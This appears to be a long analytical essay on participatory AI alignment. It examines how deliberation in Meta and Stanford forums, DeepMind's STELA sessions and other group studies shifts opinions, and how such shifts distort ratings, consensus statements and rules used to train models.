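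On other questions, opinion diverged between countries. Support for making chatbots humanlike rose from 38 to 54 percent in Spain, while in Germany it slipped from 42 to 40 percent and average support there fell significantly. In every country, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose, by 4 to 9 points. But the share who had ever used a chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 points between the surveys, so some participants had tried chatbots as well as discussed them.

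Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* states that the results informed the company's strategy on personalization and on what chatbots may remember, so the question about using past conversations without telling the user is worth examining closely. Chang and colleagues report average support on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Before | After | Change | Change beyond the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
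| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.60 |

Support fell by similar amounts in all four countries. In Germany, however, it fell about half as much in the control group, who only answered the surveys, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant. Subtracting the control group's change matters more for the proposal to make chatbots humanlike without telling the user. Support for that proposal fell significantly in every country, but only the fall in Brazil remains significant after the subtraction.

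The control groups were an imperfect comparison. Only 39 percent of the people invited to the discussions took part, while 74 percent of those assigned to the control group answered the second survey, so random assignment can't guarantee that the two sets of people were alike. The German participants, for example, started out 1.1 points less favorable to romantic uses of chatbots than the German control group.

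### Did opinions about chatbots polarize?

The figures on past conversations also show that the usual measure of polarization can classify similar shifts in opinion differently. The averages in Brazil, Spain and the United States began just above the midpoint of 5 and ended well below it. By the definition that Luskin and colleagues use, these samples moderated, because they moved away from the end they were nearer to. The German average began below the midpoint and fell, so it polarized. Yet people in all four countries turned against the proposal. On new topics, where many averages start near the middle, it helps to look at the scores themselves before counting how many groups polarized.

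With that caution, opinions about chatbots mostly moved outward. Chang and colleagues report support on the same scale for 35 questions in each of the four countries. After subtracting the control group's change, the average moved further toward the side it already leaned to in 92 cases, moved the other way in 45 and did not move in three. Outward moves made up 67 percent of the cases with any movement, compared with 45 percent in the 21 earlier polls. Of the 28 statistically significant changes, 20 were outward, but with this many comparisons, about seven of the 28 could be flukes.

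Part of the difference may arise because these are national averages, while the earlier study measured each group. But Luskin and colleagues' reasoning implies this result for an unfamiliar subject, on which people start too close to the middle. Many participants lacked opinions at first. Before the discussions, 19 percent of Germans said they didn't know whether chatbots made for amusement should be edgy and unpredictable. Afterward, 5 percent said so.

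The theory that people follow their group also predicts outward movement, because a random group can still be like-minded. Before the German discussions, only 4.6 percent of participants opposed limiting chatbots to friendly companionship. The Stanford lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the rooms as groups of ten. If the organizers filled them at random, about 62 percent would have had no opponent of the limit, so most German rooms were probably like-minded on this question.

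Opinion in those rooms did not move as Sunstein's law predicts. Average support for the limit fell from 8.23 to 7.94, the share of opponents doubled to 9 percent, and the change was significant after allowing for the control group. The briefing's arguments against the limit may have had the effect that a dissenting member would otherwise have. This was the most lopsided average in the forum, but of the 13 national averages that started at least 2.5 points from the midpoint, 11 moved further from it relative to the control group. Nearly all of these shifts were under 0.35 points, or 0.035 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is smaller than the effect of single-party groups in the British experiment and much smaller than the shift in Colorado.

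Men and women still disagreed about chatbots after deliberating in mixed groups. In Brazil, the gap between them over humanlike chatbots widened from 7 to 14 points, as men became more favorable and women less favorable. In Spain, a 19-point gap over romantic uses shrank to 12 because women moved toward the men's position. A developer who saw only the national average would miss both changes. Men may have dominated the discussions in Spain, or a good argument about personal freedom may have persuaded the women. Chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together in their views.

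### AI agents and newer polls

Meta held its next forum, on AI agents, in October 2024. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes it as five independent deliberations, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. About 900 people considered 19 proposals, and about 1,000 served as controls.

The conclusions resemble those of 2023. Participants wanted to choose actively what an agent remembers about them, instead of accepting a default or answering the question once. They were uncomfortable with agents that completed tasks without making clear what they were doing, and they preferred agents that ask clarifying questions first. They were more willing to let an agent help with personal relationships if the other person knew about it. Two sets of countries with little in common made much the same demand for openness and control,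 so it is less likely to have come from chance dynamics in particular discussion groups. The organizers may still have influenced it, since Meta and Stanford ran both forums and many proposals offered one version in which the user knows and another in which the user does not.

In 2023, participants became more likely to think that AI would make people feel less lonely, with a rise of about 10 points in Spain and almost none in Brazil. In 2024, support for this claim fell. This is a reason not to assume that informed people everywhere would change their views in the same direction as participants in one forum. It doesn't show that either group was wrong, because the countries and the technology were different.

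Polls on AI have since spread beyond Meta. In October 2025, the Stanford lab held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which dealt with proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about things like jobs, health care and housing. It included 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The lab has also run a poll in Taiwan on using AI to improve the reliability of information, which it lists among its *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*. The forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft and other companies followed in November 2025, and the lab planned a larger one with more companies for 2026.

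## AI projects that hold separate sessions for each community

Deliberative polls mix people of different backgrounds, but some AI projects separate them on purpose. The most detailed example is STELA, a Google DeepMind study in which Bergman and colleagues held separate sessions for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants in the United States. Participants in each session shared an identity but did not necessarily hold similar views.

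### How STELA turned conversations into rules

The researchers first asked experts on identity-based abuse to list themes of demeaning speech about each community, such as the stereotype that Southeast Asian Americans have poor hygiene. They then had a language model play both a hostile user and a chatbot, and searched the resulting dialogues for borderline cases that might start a discussion. In one, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that someone who has worked in industry for five years is no longer underprivileged.

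Between December 2022 and March 2023, 44 people took part, with 9 to 12 from each community. Before their session, they rated six to nine dialogues on a scale from 1 (not appropriate) to 7 (fully appropriate) and explained their ratings. They then met by video for 90 minutes in groups of four to six, with two groups per community. A professional moderator took them through the same dialogues and asked them to explain their first ratings and respond to each other. After discussing each dialogue, they rated it again without seeing one another's answers.

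The rules came from what participants said, not from their ratings. Two researchers took notes and separately turned complaints and suggestions into provisional rules. For example, when a participant said a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote a rule against being rude or judgmental toward the user. They kept a rule even if only one of them had written it down. They then merged similar rules from different sessions and asked four outside experts to check that the wording was faithful to the participants' comments. They ended up with 38 rules.

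This procedure records whether anyone raised a point, but not how many people agreed. If one person objected to a reply and four others defended the reply, the researchers could still have written a rule against it, because they did not turn defenses into rules. A shift in a group's average rating would not change the rules by itself. The rules depend much more on which subjects came up and who felt able to speak, so a conversation could distort them without polarizing the group.

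### What the communities asked for

Bergman and colleagues sorted the rules into ten categories and compared them with Anthropic's 2023 rules for Claude, DeepMind's rules for its earlier chatbot Sparrow, and Meta's rules for Llama 2. The table lists the categories with the clearest differences. Some rules count in more than one category.

| Share of rules about | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
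|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Being impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Being helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Being humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Respecting human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

Participants wanted chatbots to cite sources, avoid guessing who the user was, and admit uncertainty about complicated social questions. In the discussions, participants also gave reasons that a rating could not have captured. One African American participant said that a chatbot's explanation of the digital divide was partly correct but left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

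The contrast with the developers comes partly from what the researchers asked people to discuss. Nobody brought up existential risk or the right to privacy, but the dialogues were about stereotypes, and a conversation about a scholarship is unlikely to lead to either subject. The share of rules about harm may also be small partly because the researchers had left out the most toxic dialogues. A missing rule is therefore weak evidence that a community doesn't care about the subject.

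### One community or one conversation?

All four communities wanted accurate information and objected to stereotypes and prejudice. Other rules each came from only one community. Latino participants wanted chatbots to avoid the term "illegal aliens", African American participants said a chatbot should not infer race from skin color, and Southeast Asian participants objected to denigrating a group's customs.

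Each community discussed dialogues about itself, so these are not necessarily its distinctive values. The experts had listed calling Latino people "illegals" as one of the themes, so a rule about that language was most likely to come up in the Latino sessions. African American participants might have objected to the term just as strongly if someone had asked them.

A rule attributed to a community could come from a single conversation. Suppose one woman mentions that a chatbot assumed she had children, two others say it has happened to them, and the group spends ten minutes on it. In another women's session, nobody happens to think of it. The researchers would still record a rule from the women's community, although only one of the two sessions raised the issue. To tell a community's concern from one group's, they would need to check whether it came up repeatedly in separate sessions of that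 community and rarely in other communities' sessions.

Two sessions per community are not enough for this, especially because the second did not repeat the first. Bergman and colleagues asked each community's first group what was missing from the dialogues and used the answers to choose dialogues for the second. This was a sensible way to cover more subjects. But if the two groups raised different concerns, the new dialogues might be the reason, and if they raised the same ones, the second group might have been responding to the first group's suggestions.

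The differences in emphasis between communities are also small. The widest gap in any category is for being considerate, which accounts for four of the 21 entries from the women's sessions and none of the 21 from the Latino sessions. If chance alone divided four entries between these two communities, all four would end up in the same one about one time in nine. With eight categories and six pairs of communities, a gap of that size is not surprising.

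The rules that all four communities wanted have better support, because separate groups arrived at them while discussing different dialogues. Bergman and colleagues similarly say that particular views may vary if someone repeats the study, but that other researchers could check the main concerns, especially those several communities shared.

### Ratings before and after

STELA's ratings could show whether discussion changed people's opinions. The 44 participants each rated six to nine dialogues twice, which should give roughly 260 to 400 pairs of ratings, or fewer if people skipped some. A researcher could use these pairs to calculate polarization and homogenization for each dialogue in each session. The study's main text reports the rules but gives no figures for how the ratings changed. Bergman and colleagues offer their data on request, so this analysis may still be possible.

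The result would be hard to interpret, however, because there were no mixed sessions to show whether a shift came from shared identity or from discussion itself. The study also had no survey-only control group, which matters because people's views in Meta's forums became more alike even when they only answered the surveys. And because people influenced one another within each session, the 44 opinions are not independent, and the study effectively has a sample of eight conversations.

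The format removed some of the known pressures but not others. Unlike the groups in Colorado, participants did not have to agree on anything, and a moderator made sure they took turns. But the moderator also asked participants to explain their first ratings, so they learned where the others stood, which deliberative polls try to prevent. They also had no balanced briefing or expert panel to supply arguments that nobody in the group had thought of. Both social comparison and a one-sided pool of arguments could therefore have affected the second ratings.

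More recent work has not settled whether discussion among similar people distorts their values. The Street Review project compared judgments from before and after discussion but did not isolate the effect of putting similar people together. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), Anthropic's partner in the 2023 constitution project, has since shifted its focus to individual communities. CIP's *Community Models* describes the goal as letting people define rules for AI systems according to their own values. If a developer gave each community its own rules, a chance turn in one community's discussion would affect those rules more, since no other community's answers would dilute it.

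### The case for separate sessions

The main reason to accept these uncertainties is that mixed sessions can distort people's views too. According to *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016), someone who is the only member of a disadvantaged group in the room may feel that others are watching her and expect her to speak for everyone like her. In experiments, women alone among men spoke less, were less likely to raise issues of particular concern to women, and seemed less authoritative to others. Men alone among women suffered no comparable effects.

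In women-only groups, women spoke more, raised those issues often and were less sensitive to criticism. Women who started with the least confidence gained the most. These groups also chose more generous support for the poor, which Abdullah and colleagues take as a sign that women could act on their real preferences. It could also mean that groups already leaning toward generosity pushed themselves further. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that the mixed group's answer is undistorted and that any difference comes from distortion in the separate session.

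They also argue that separate sessions can reduce conformity. People tend to overestimate how much members of their own group agree with each other. A woman in a mixed group may defend what she takes to be the women's view, then discover in a women's group that other women disagree with it. If people move toward what they imagine their group typically thinks, hearing a range of opinions from that group should make them do so less.

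This argument depends on the members having different opinions, so Abdullah and colleagues recommend grouping people by their position in society rather than by their existing opinions on the issue. People in the same position often have similar experiences and ask similar questions without reaching the same conclusions. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American newspaper that covers the news from the standpoint of Black Americans but publishes opinions ranging from libertarian to socialist. They also want the members of each separate session to talk with people outside their group at a later stage.

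In *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) describe trying this in California. In October 2006, 12 people from groups with little access to fast internet, including disabled, elderly and low-income people, met over three weekends to consider whether local governments should build broadband networks. They read a briefing paper, questioned 11 experts and had to agree on recommendations.

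The panel raised an issue the organizers had missed. After a blind member described how someone had stolen his identity, others talked about their own fears for their privacy and security online, and these concerns became a major part of the panel's recommendations. One organizer regularly taught about online privacy, but nobody had thought to include it in the briefing. For a project meant to discover problems, this may be the best argument for a separate session, and it holds even if average ratings are inaccurate.

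The panel's members also became more aware of their differences. After the first weekend, many could not name anything they disagreed about, but by the end all 12 could. They argued for a long time about whether poor households should get free service. Some feared that people would not value a free service or that it would be worse. They compromised on a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as full-price service.

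Karpowitz and colleagues conclude that the panel avoided harmful polarization. But they base this mostly on members' impressions and on the compromises, and they report no before-and-after scores for opinions about broadband policy. A group can notice more disagreement and still shift toward the side it favored. Ten of the 12 members said they had rethought their initial positions, but not in which direction. The panel was also quite varied, with several ethnicities and age groups, and seven members had college degrees. A control group of 15 other people only took the surveys. There was no mixed panel, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot say whether separate discussion works better.

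The Finnish immigration experiment, with 207 participants, allowed a direct comparison between like-minded and mixed groups. In *Talking with like-minded people*, Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund (2017) expected discussion to be more equal in like-minded groups, and expected people with fewer resources to feel more politically capable after talking to others who agreed with them. But people with more resources tended to be more active in both kinds of group. Those with fewer resources did feel that discussion was more equal in like-minded groups, though this doesn't show that they had an equal share of the conversation or felt more capable.

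These groups were alike in opinion, not in social position, so the experiment does not rule out larger benefits from separating people by status. Its results are still a reason for caution about projects like STELA, which deliberately varied household income within each community. A women-only session removes the inequality between women and men, but a confident woman with a university degree may still do most of the talking.

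In the 21 deliberative polls that Luskin and colleagues studied, men and better-educated people hardly influenced which way groups moved, which is another reason for caution about holding separate sessions. Abdullah and colleagues reply that most of the encouraging research concerns this one format, which does not require a group decision. They add that studies seldom show whether less privileged participants thought they had an equal say. A developer who runs ordinary focus groups therefore has more reason to hold separate sessions than one who runs a deliberative poll.

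### The same people in both kinds of group

In April 2024, 35 residents of Winterthur, Switzerland, met to decide which cultural projects the city should fund, discussing them in like-minded groups and then in mixed groups on the same day. They had already voted online on 56 proposals. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes how the organizers used these votes to place each person on a two-dimensional map of preferences. The organizers then cut the map into six wedges with similar numbers of people in each. Each wedge became a like-minded group for the first round, and the organizers mixed people from different wedges for the second. In both rounds, each group chose and ranked five projects.

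| | Like-minded round | Mixed round |
|---|---|---|
| Found it easy to reach a decision | 83% | 65% |
| Thought the decisions reflected their preferences | 76% | 55% |

People found the like-minded round more satisfying, but this would be expected if they already wanted the same projects. The gaps also represent few people. The percentages are consistent with 29 answers, which would make the difference about five people on the first question and six on the second.

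Yang and Bachmann also calculated how closely each group's choices matched its members' earlier votes, giving more weight to projects the group ranked higher. On a typical measure of this match, people aged 33 or under scored 0.33 in the like-minded round and 0.28 in the mixed one. Women's scores fell from 0.35 to 0.30, while those of men and older people rose. One would expect this pattern if older men had more influence in mixed groups. But only the result for younger people was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.047). The researchers ran five such tests, and if there were no real differences, at least one would be significant by chance about a fifth of the time.

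The two rounds differed most clearly in which projects the groups chose. Mixed groups tended to favor projects that had been popular in the online vote, while like-minded groups followed that vote less closely. Mixed groups also more often settled matters by counting support with sticky notes. Of the 17 projects funded through the discussions, seven would have won on votes alone, seven owed their success mainly to the like-minded round, and three mainly to the mixed round.

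This supports the claim that separate groups give minority interests a better chance, but it doesn't show that discussion changed anyone's mind. Six groups with different tastes would choose different projects even without discussion. The like-minded round also always came first, so some of the differences between rounds may reflect tiredness or what people had heard earlier. To find out whether opinions shifted, the organizers would have needed people to vote individually again after each round.

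Yang and Bachmann describe another event, held in Taipei in December 2024, where 44 people voted on divisive statements about AI regulation, discussed them and voted again. But the moderators called on people from different opinion groups to speak, so the event tested mixed discussion.

### When a group follows one of its members

All of these projects assume that a group's answer is related to what its members think. An Austrian study shows that the two can be only loosely related. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave eight small groups information about an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. The groups had ten minutes to decide whether the public employment agency should use it. Members also voted on anonymous slips before they received the information and after the group's decision.

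One group consisted of four retired volunteers from a civil-society organization. Three initially opposed the algorithm and one supported it. The supporter said that even a flawed system was better than a counselor who dislikes you. Another member thought the algorithm's introduction was inevitable, and a third offered to go along with the majority. All four eventually said yes, though one was still leaning toward no and another described saying yes as a way to reach an overall solution, not a change of mind.

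In a second group, three of the four members began in favor of the algorithm. One of them then read how it weighted people's characteristics and was shocked to find that it rated men above women and counted care duties only for women. Another member called these strong arguments, and the group decided against the algorithm. In the private vote afterward, all four opposed it.

If a no counts as 0 and a yes as 1, the first group's average went from 0.25 to 1 and the second's from 0.75 to 0. Each group moved away from the side it first leaned toward, so P is −0.75 for both. Each also went from a 3-to-1 split to complete agreement, so H is about 0.43 for both. The measures are the same even though one group had found a serious flaw in the algorithm and the other mostly wanted to finish. Neither group polarized, so a developer who checked only for polarization would have missed the problem in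 the first group.

Schmude and colleagues hesitate to call the first case groupthink, because the members admitted their doubts and did not pretend to be unanimous. They also wonder what would have happened in the second group if its most persuasive member had argued for the algorithm.

All four members of the first group also voted yes on the anonymous slips, including the two who had just said they were not really persuaded. Those two may have come around by then, or they may have wanted to be consistent with what they had said aloud. STELA's second ratings were also anonymous and collected right after discussion, so they might have missed similar doubts, although STELA's participants were under less pressure because they did not need to agree.

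In other groups, seven people voted yes on their private slips after their group had decided no. Three of them belonged to a group of five job-seekers, so that group's official answer was the opposite of what most of its members said in private.

That group and another made up largely of job-seekers also had the most trouble working together. Both found the written explanations hard to use, and some members gave up, including one who said she was "too stupid" for the task. The groups that cooperated best consisted of job counselors and trainers who knew and trusted one another. There were too few groups to separate the effects of trust, education and difficult reading material. But these job-seekers were the people the algorithm would have scored, and meeting among themselves did not give them the confidence that advocates of separate sessions hope for.

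## What a shifted result does to an alignment target

Engineers seldom train a model directly on a conversation. Someone first turns it into ratings, an agreed statement or a set of rules, and each of these preserves different information about the discussion. The same shift in a group's views may therefore completely change one kind of target and have no effect on another.

### Three routes into a model

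| What discussion did | Averaged ratings | Consensus statement | Rules written from transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average moved outward | Changes the target | Changes the target, sometimes by more | Matters only if people complain about different things |
| Views became more alike | Invisible unless someone keeps the spread | Invisible | Fewer conflicting rules |
| Members became surer | Invisible | May produce firmer wording | May produce firmer wording |
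| Nobody raised a subject | No effect on the set questions | Leaves a gap | Leaves a gap |

Averaged ratings are the simplest route to an alignment target, but many training methods use only part of the information in them. When a reward model learns only which reply people prefer, a change in the order of the ratings matters more than a general drop in scores. Suppose a group rates one reply 6 out of 7 and another 4, then lowers the scores to 5 and 3 after discussion. The group still prefers the first reply, so the model would learn the same thing as before. If the first reply instead fell to 3 while the second stayed at 4, the model would learn the opposite preference.

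A consensus statement can be more extreme than what the group's members would write alone, as the dollar awards were in the mock-jury experiment by Schkade and colleagues. The statement also doesn't show private doubts, so the four Austrian pensioners who agreed to the job-seeker algorithm while still unsure about it would look like supporters. If the group has become more certain, it may write "must never" where its members would have written "should usually avoid", and a model trained on the text would follow the stronger wording.

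*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes annotators who labeled sentences for prejudice against autistic people. Half of them, when working alone, gave some sentences an intermediate label for prejudice against disabled people in general, but as a group they labeled every sentence either anti-autistic or unrelated. They also felt less confident in a group about saying that a sentence was not prejudiced. A model trained on the group's labels could not learn a distinction that half the annotators had made on their own. The group may just have wanted a simpler scheme, since two labels also produced the most agreement when people worked separately.

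When researchers write rules from transcripts, as in STELA, a single complaint can lead to a rule, so the main danger is that people stay silent. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, write that STELA and Anthropic's public constitution each merged their participants' input into a single set of principles, with little room for conflicting views. They doubt that a STELA rule against pretending to know the user personally suits every use. The rule would make little sense for a video-game character who is supposed to be the player's oldest friend.

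Developers also choose which results to keep. Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models. A result may therefore never reach the model, whether it is distorted or sound.

### Pooling two groups that never met

The Colorado ratings show what can happen when a project averages groups that talked separately. Schkade and colleagues did not use the ratings to train an AI, but suppose a developer had, giving the two cities equal weight.

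| | Pooled average, before | Pooled average, after | Gap between cities, before | Gap between cities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming treaty | 7.16 | 6.21 | 4.06 | 6.47 |
| Affirmative action | 4.33 | 4.00 | 2.97 | 4.77 |
| Civil unions | 5.85 | 5.94 | 6.74 | 7.50 |

After the discussions, the liberals supported the climate treaty slightly more and the conservatives much less, and neither side had heard the other's case. The pooled average fell because the conservatives moved further than the liberals, who were already near the top of the scale. The developer would conclude from the average that people had become less supportive of the treaty. If the developer adopted every proposal that averaged at least 7, the treaty would have passed before the discussions and failed after them.

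On civil unions, the two cities moved in opposite directions. The shifts nearly canceled out, so the pooled average rose by only 0.09 and the developer would conclude that almost nothing had happened. But each city was now 3.75 points from that average, up from 3.37, so a model trained on it would suit both cities a little less.

Some projects avoid averages and look for proposals that both sides support. According to Konya and colleagues, Polis scores a statement by multiplying the share of one cluster that supports it by the share of the other. The Colorado study reported ratings instead of shares, but as a rough substitute, each city's average can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the treaty, the score is then

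before: 0.91 × 0.46 = 0.42

after: 0.94 × 0.22 = 0.21

For civil unions it falls from 0.15 to 0.13, even though the pooled average rose. This method reflects the polarization that the average missed, but the effect is to reject the proposal. A project that let two camps talk separately and then kept only what both supported could end up with fewer rules than if nobody had talked. On the subjects the project dropped, the model would follow whatever its developer or its earlier training supplied.

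### Why 48 people may count as 19

The 48 participants in a project with eight sessions of six people don't give 48 independent opinions, because a vivid story told in one session may change the answers of all six people there. Medical researchers have the same problem with group therapy. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* describes trials that assign people individually but treat them in groups, where contact among the members can make their results more alike. It also notes that this may affect only one arm. In a deliberative poll, it affects the participants but not the control group, which only answers the survey.

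The standard correction divides the number of people by a "design effect". *Evidence‐informed practice versus evidence‐based practice educational interventions for improving knowledge, attitudes, understanding*, a systematic review, takes the formula from the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people, m is the size of each group, and ρ (rho) measures how similar people in the same group are. ρ is 0 if groupmates are no more alike than people from different groups, and 1 if every group is unanimous and only the groups differ.

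The formula comes from the variance of an average. If single ratings have variance σ², the average of n independent ratings has variance σ²/n. If the ratings come from groups of m people and have correlation ρ within each group, the variance rises to σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n, because each person shares part of her deviation with the m − 1 others in her group. The effective sample is the number of independent people whose average would have the same variance.

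With 48 people in groups of six and an invented ρ of 0.3, the calculation is

48 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 48 / 2.5 = 19.2

The effective sample would be about 38 if ρ were 0.05, and eight, the number of groups, if ρ were 1. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range for ρ of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching at a clinical site or in a training program. People who spend an hour trying to persuade one another might well be more alike than that, but a project would have to estimate ρ from its own data.

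Adding groups increases the effective sample more than enlarging the existing ones. With 96 people, 16 groups of six would raise the effective sample from 19 to 38, while eight groups of 12 would raise it to only 22.

Discussion can also make a result less precise while making it look more precise. Suppose people are assigned to groups at random, and the standard deviation of their ratings is 0.25 before the sessions and 0.20 afterward, when ρ is 0.3. A developer who ignored the groups would calculate that the standard error of the average, a measure of its likely error, had fallen from 0.036 to 0.029, when it had actually risen to 0.046.

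The formula treats the groups as a random selection from all the groups that might have met. In a project like STELA, some of the difference between groups comes from the choice of communities, and that difference is part of what the project is meant to measure, so the correction makes more sense within each community. Eleven women in two sessions, with ρ at 0.3, would count as about five independent participants.

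Training doesn't make this correction automatically. Unless engineers specify which ratings came from the same session, six people who repeat one member's judgment give the model six examples of it.

### Agreement made in the room

When discussion narrows the spread of scores, the result is easy to mistake for consensus, especially if a project counts how many people pass some threshold. In the invented example of eight people scoring a rule about drug doses, the average rose by less than 0.09, but the number of people scoring at least 0.8 rose from three to seven. If that score counts as strong support, the project would report 88 percent strong support instead of 38 percent. That sounds much more settled, even though most participants may have moved by only a tenth of the scale.

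Feedback from people who never talked to each other shows why disagreement is worth keeping. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot replies to prompts about gender for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. People who rated the same reply disagreed roughly 85 percent of the time.

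The researchers then trained seven small language models on feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black raters' feedback was similar. The choice of raters therefore affects the model, though modestly. The effects also seem specific, since training on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness. If discussion shifted one community's ratings on a single subject, a model trained on those ratings might change mainly on that subject.

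Raters within each group often disagreed about toxicity. Their agreement scores were between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on women's feedback therefore learned from an average of their differing ratings.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling that disagreement.

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
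|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The last result is partly due to the smaller amount of data, because raters agreed completely on only about 260 of the 1,761 replies. But averaging the ratings and using only the first rater's both leave one rating per reply, and averaging worked much better, so the other raters' opinions must have contained useful information.

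If a discussion brings six people to the same score before anyone writes it down, engineers can't recover the disagreement later. Less of what the members originally thought may be lost if the group settles near their original average than if it adopts the view of the majority or the first speaker. This is an extrapolation, because the raters in this study never met. The researchers also used another language model to score toxicity, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily reflect its raters' values any better.

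*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that developers who aim for one aligned model already rely on an "illusion of consensus", and that a single reward model can erase minority views. Konya and colleagues give a practical reason to identify disagreements too. A legislature that passes a few laws a year can look for proposals that nearly everyone supports, but developers of an AI agent that takes many different actions also need to know which ones people would object to. Points of agreement provide examples of acceptable behavior but don't show its limits.

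### The case for views after discussion

A developer who surveys people before and after they deliberate has two possible targets and must decide which one represents their values. Konya and colleagues argue for the later one. They want powerful systems, including AI, to follow "the will of humanity", and they follow Thomas Hobbes in defining will as the last desire or aversion before a person acts. On this view, a preference that changes during deliberation was unfinished, and the preference that remains at the end is what the person wants.

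Konya and colleagues also separate well-informed from misinformed will. Someone might oppose a tax law because she thinks it will raise her taxes, when it would lower them. Someone else might want to abolish nuclear reactors because he wants people not to die painfully and mistakenly believes reactors cause cancer. An AI that served these mistaken preferences would work against the people who hold them. They therefore give priority to what people want for its own sake and to preferences that rest on accurate beliefs.

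Konya and colleagues' best example is Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, in which 100 people met over five weekends in 2016 and 2017. In the assembly, 64 percent supported abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, and in the 2018 referendum, 66.4 percent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. They take the similar figures as evidence that the assembly was a reasonable proxy for an informed public.

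That is encouraging but weak evidence. With 100 people, the assembly's figure has a margin of error of more than 9 points, and the two votes were on different questions. Campaigners also used the assembly's report to inform voters, so the two results were not independent. The assembly was a representative group that heard expert evidence, so we can infer little from it about a like-minded group that hears none. Konya and colleagues list many challenges for deliberative technology, including manipulation and unrepresentative samples, but not group polarization.

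Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives another reason to distrust first answers. People adapt to their circumstances, so those who have had few opportunities may ask for less than they deserve. If they start to demand more after talking to one another, the shift may correct an earlier distortion. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that the preferences people express can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating. It also argues that training a model to win raters' approval aligns it with the rating procedure, which doesn't necessarily make it just.

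The argument is weakest where it treats preferences stated after discussion as informed. Konya and colleagues write that preferences change, ideally, because people understand reality better. But a person's last preference before she fills in the form may equally be the one that the loudest member favored. Hobbes's definition fits both cases. *How Deliberation Happens* sets out to rebut a broader skeptical view that people mostly look for reasons to support conclusions they have already reached. If the skeptics are right, people hold the same opinions after discussion and have only found better arguments for them.

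Even a rational and well-informed person can want to harm others, as Gabriel points out. For this reason, *Position* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences as the target and proposes fixed requirements of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for variation only within them. Under these requirements, a group's discussion could not lead to a chatbot being allowed to lie. But many of the questions that developers put to the public, such as what a chatbot should remember, fall within the permitted range, so distortion would matter there as much as before. The essay also justifies its requirements as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, a claim researchers could test by asking people.

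### The case for views before discussion

The argument for using first answers is that they better represent the people who will use the product. Almost none of a chatbot's users will have spent a weekend with a briefing and a panel of experts. If a developer trains the model on what a few hundred people concluded after doing so, everyone else gets rules that they didn't choose and might not accept. First answers also give more statistical information, because people who answer separately haven't influenced one another in the study, so 48 people provide close to 48 independent answers. Sunstein treats averaging individual judgments as a serious alternative to deliberation, though averaging doesn't cancel out errors that most people share.

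However, friends and the news have already shaped people's first answers, and on unfamiliar questions there may be no settled opinion to record. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, and that preferences exist at several levels, from a passing wish to a long-term commitment. It is unclear which level should have authority. Someone may want a chatbot to flatter her today but also want, on the whole, to hear the truth. A quick rating would probably capture the first wish and a discussion the second, even without group pressure.

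### Keeping both

A project can keep both sets of answers and compare them. The developer doesn't have to choose between them where they agree, and any difference shows that the answer depends on how people were asked, so the developer can be more careful about turning it into a firm rule. In Colorado, a record of both would have shown that conservatives' opposition to the treaty was new, while they already opposed civil unions when they arrived.

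A developer with two conflicting records still has to decide how the model should behave, and could average them. Tomašev and colleagues mention a similar proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks that a person whose values change should give weight to those of her past, present and expected future selves. With equal weights, the pooled support for the treaty would be about 6.7. But there is no obvious reason to weight the records equally. The later answers deserve less weight if they came from conformity than if they came from evidence, and a developer can't tell which from the difference between the two scores.

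Scores also miss some of the purposes of discussion. *Change for the Better* notes that many theories of deliberation don't require overall opinion to change, provided that people change their reasons, their respect for others, or how legitimate they find the outcome. Someone might still rate a rule at 7 but now understand why others hate it, and neither survey would record that gain.

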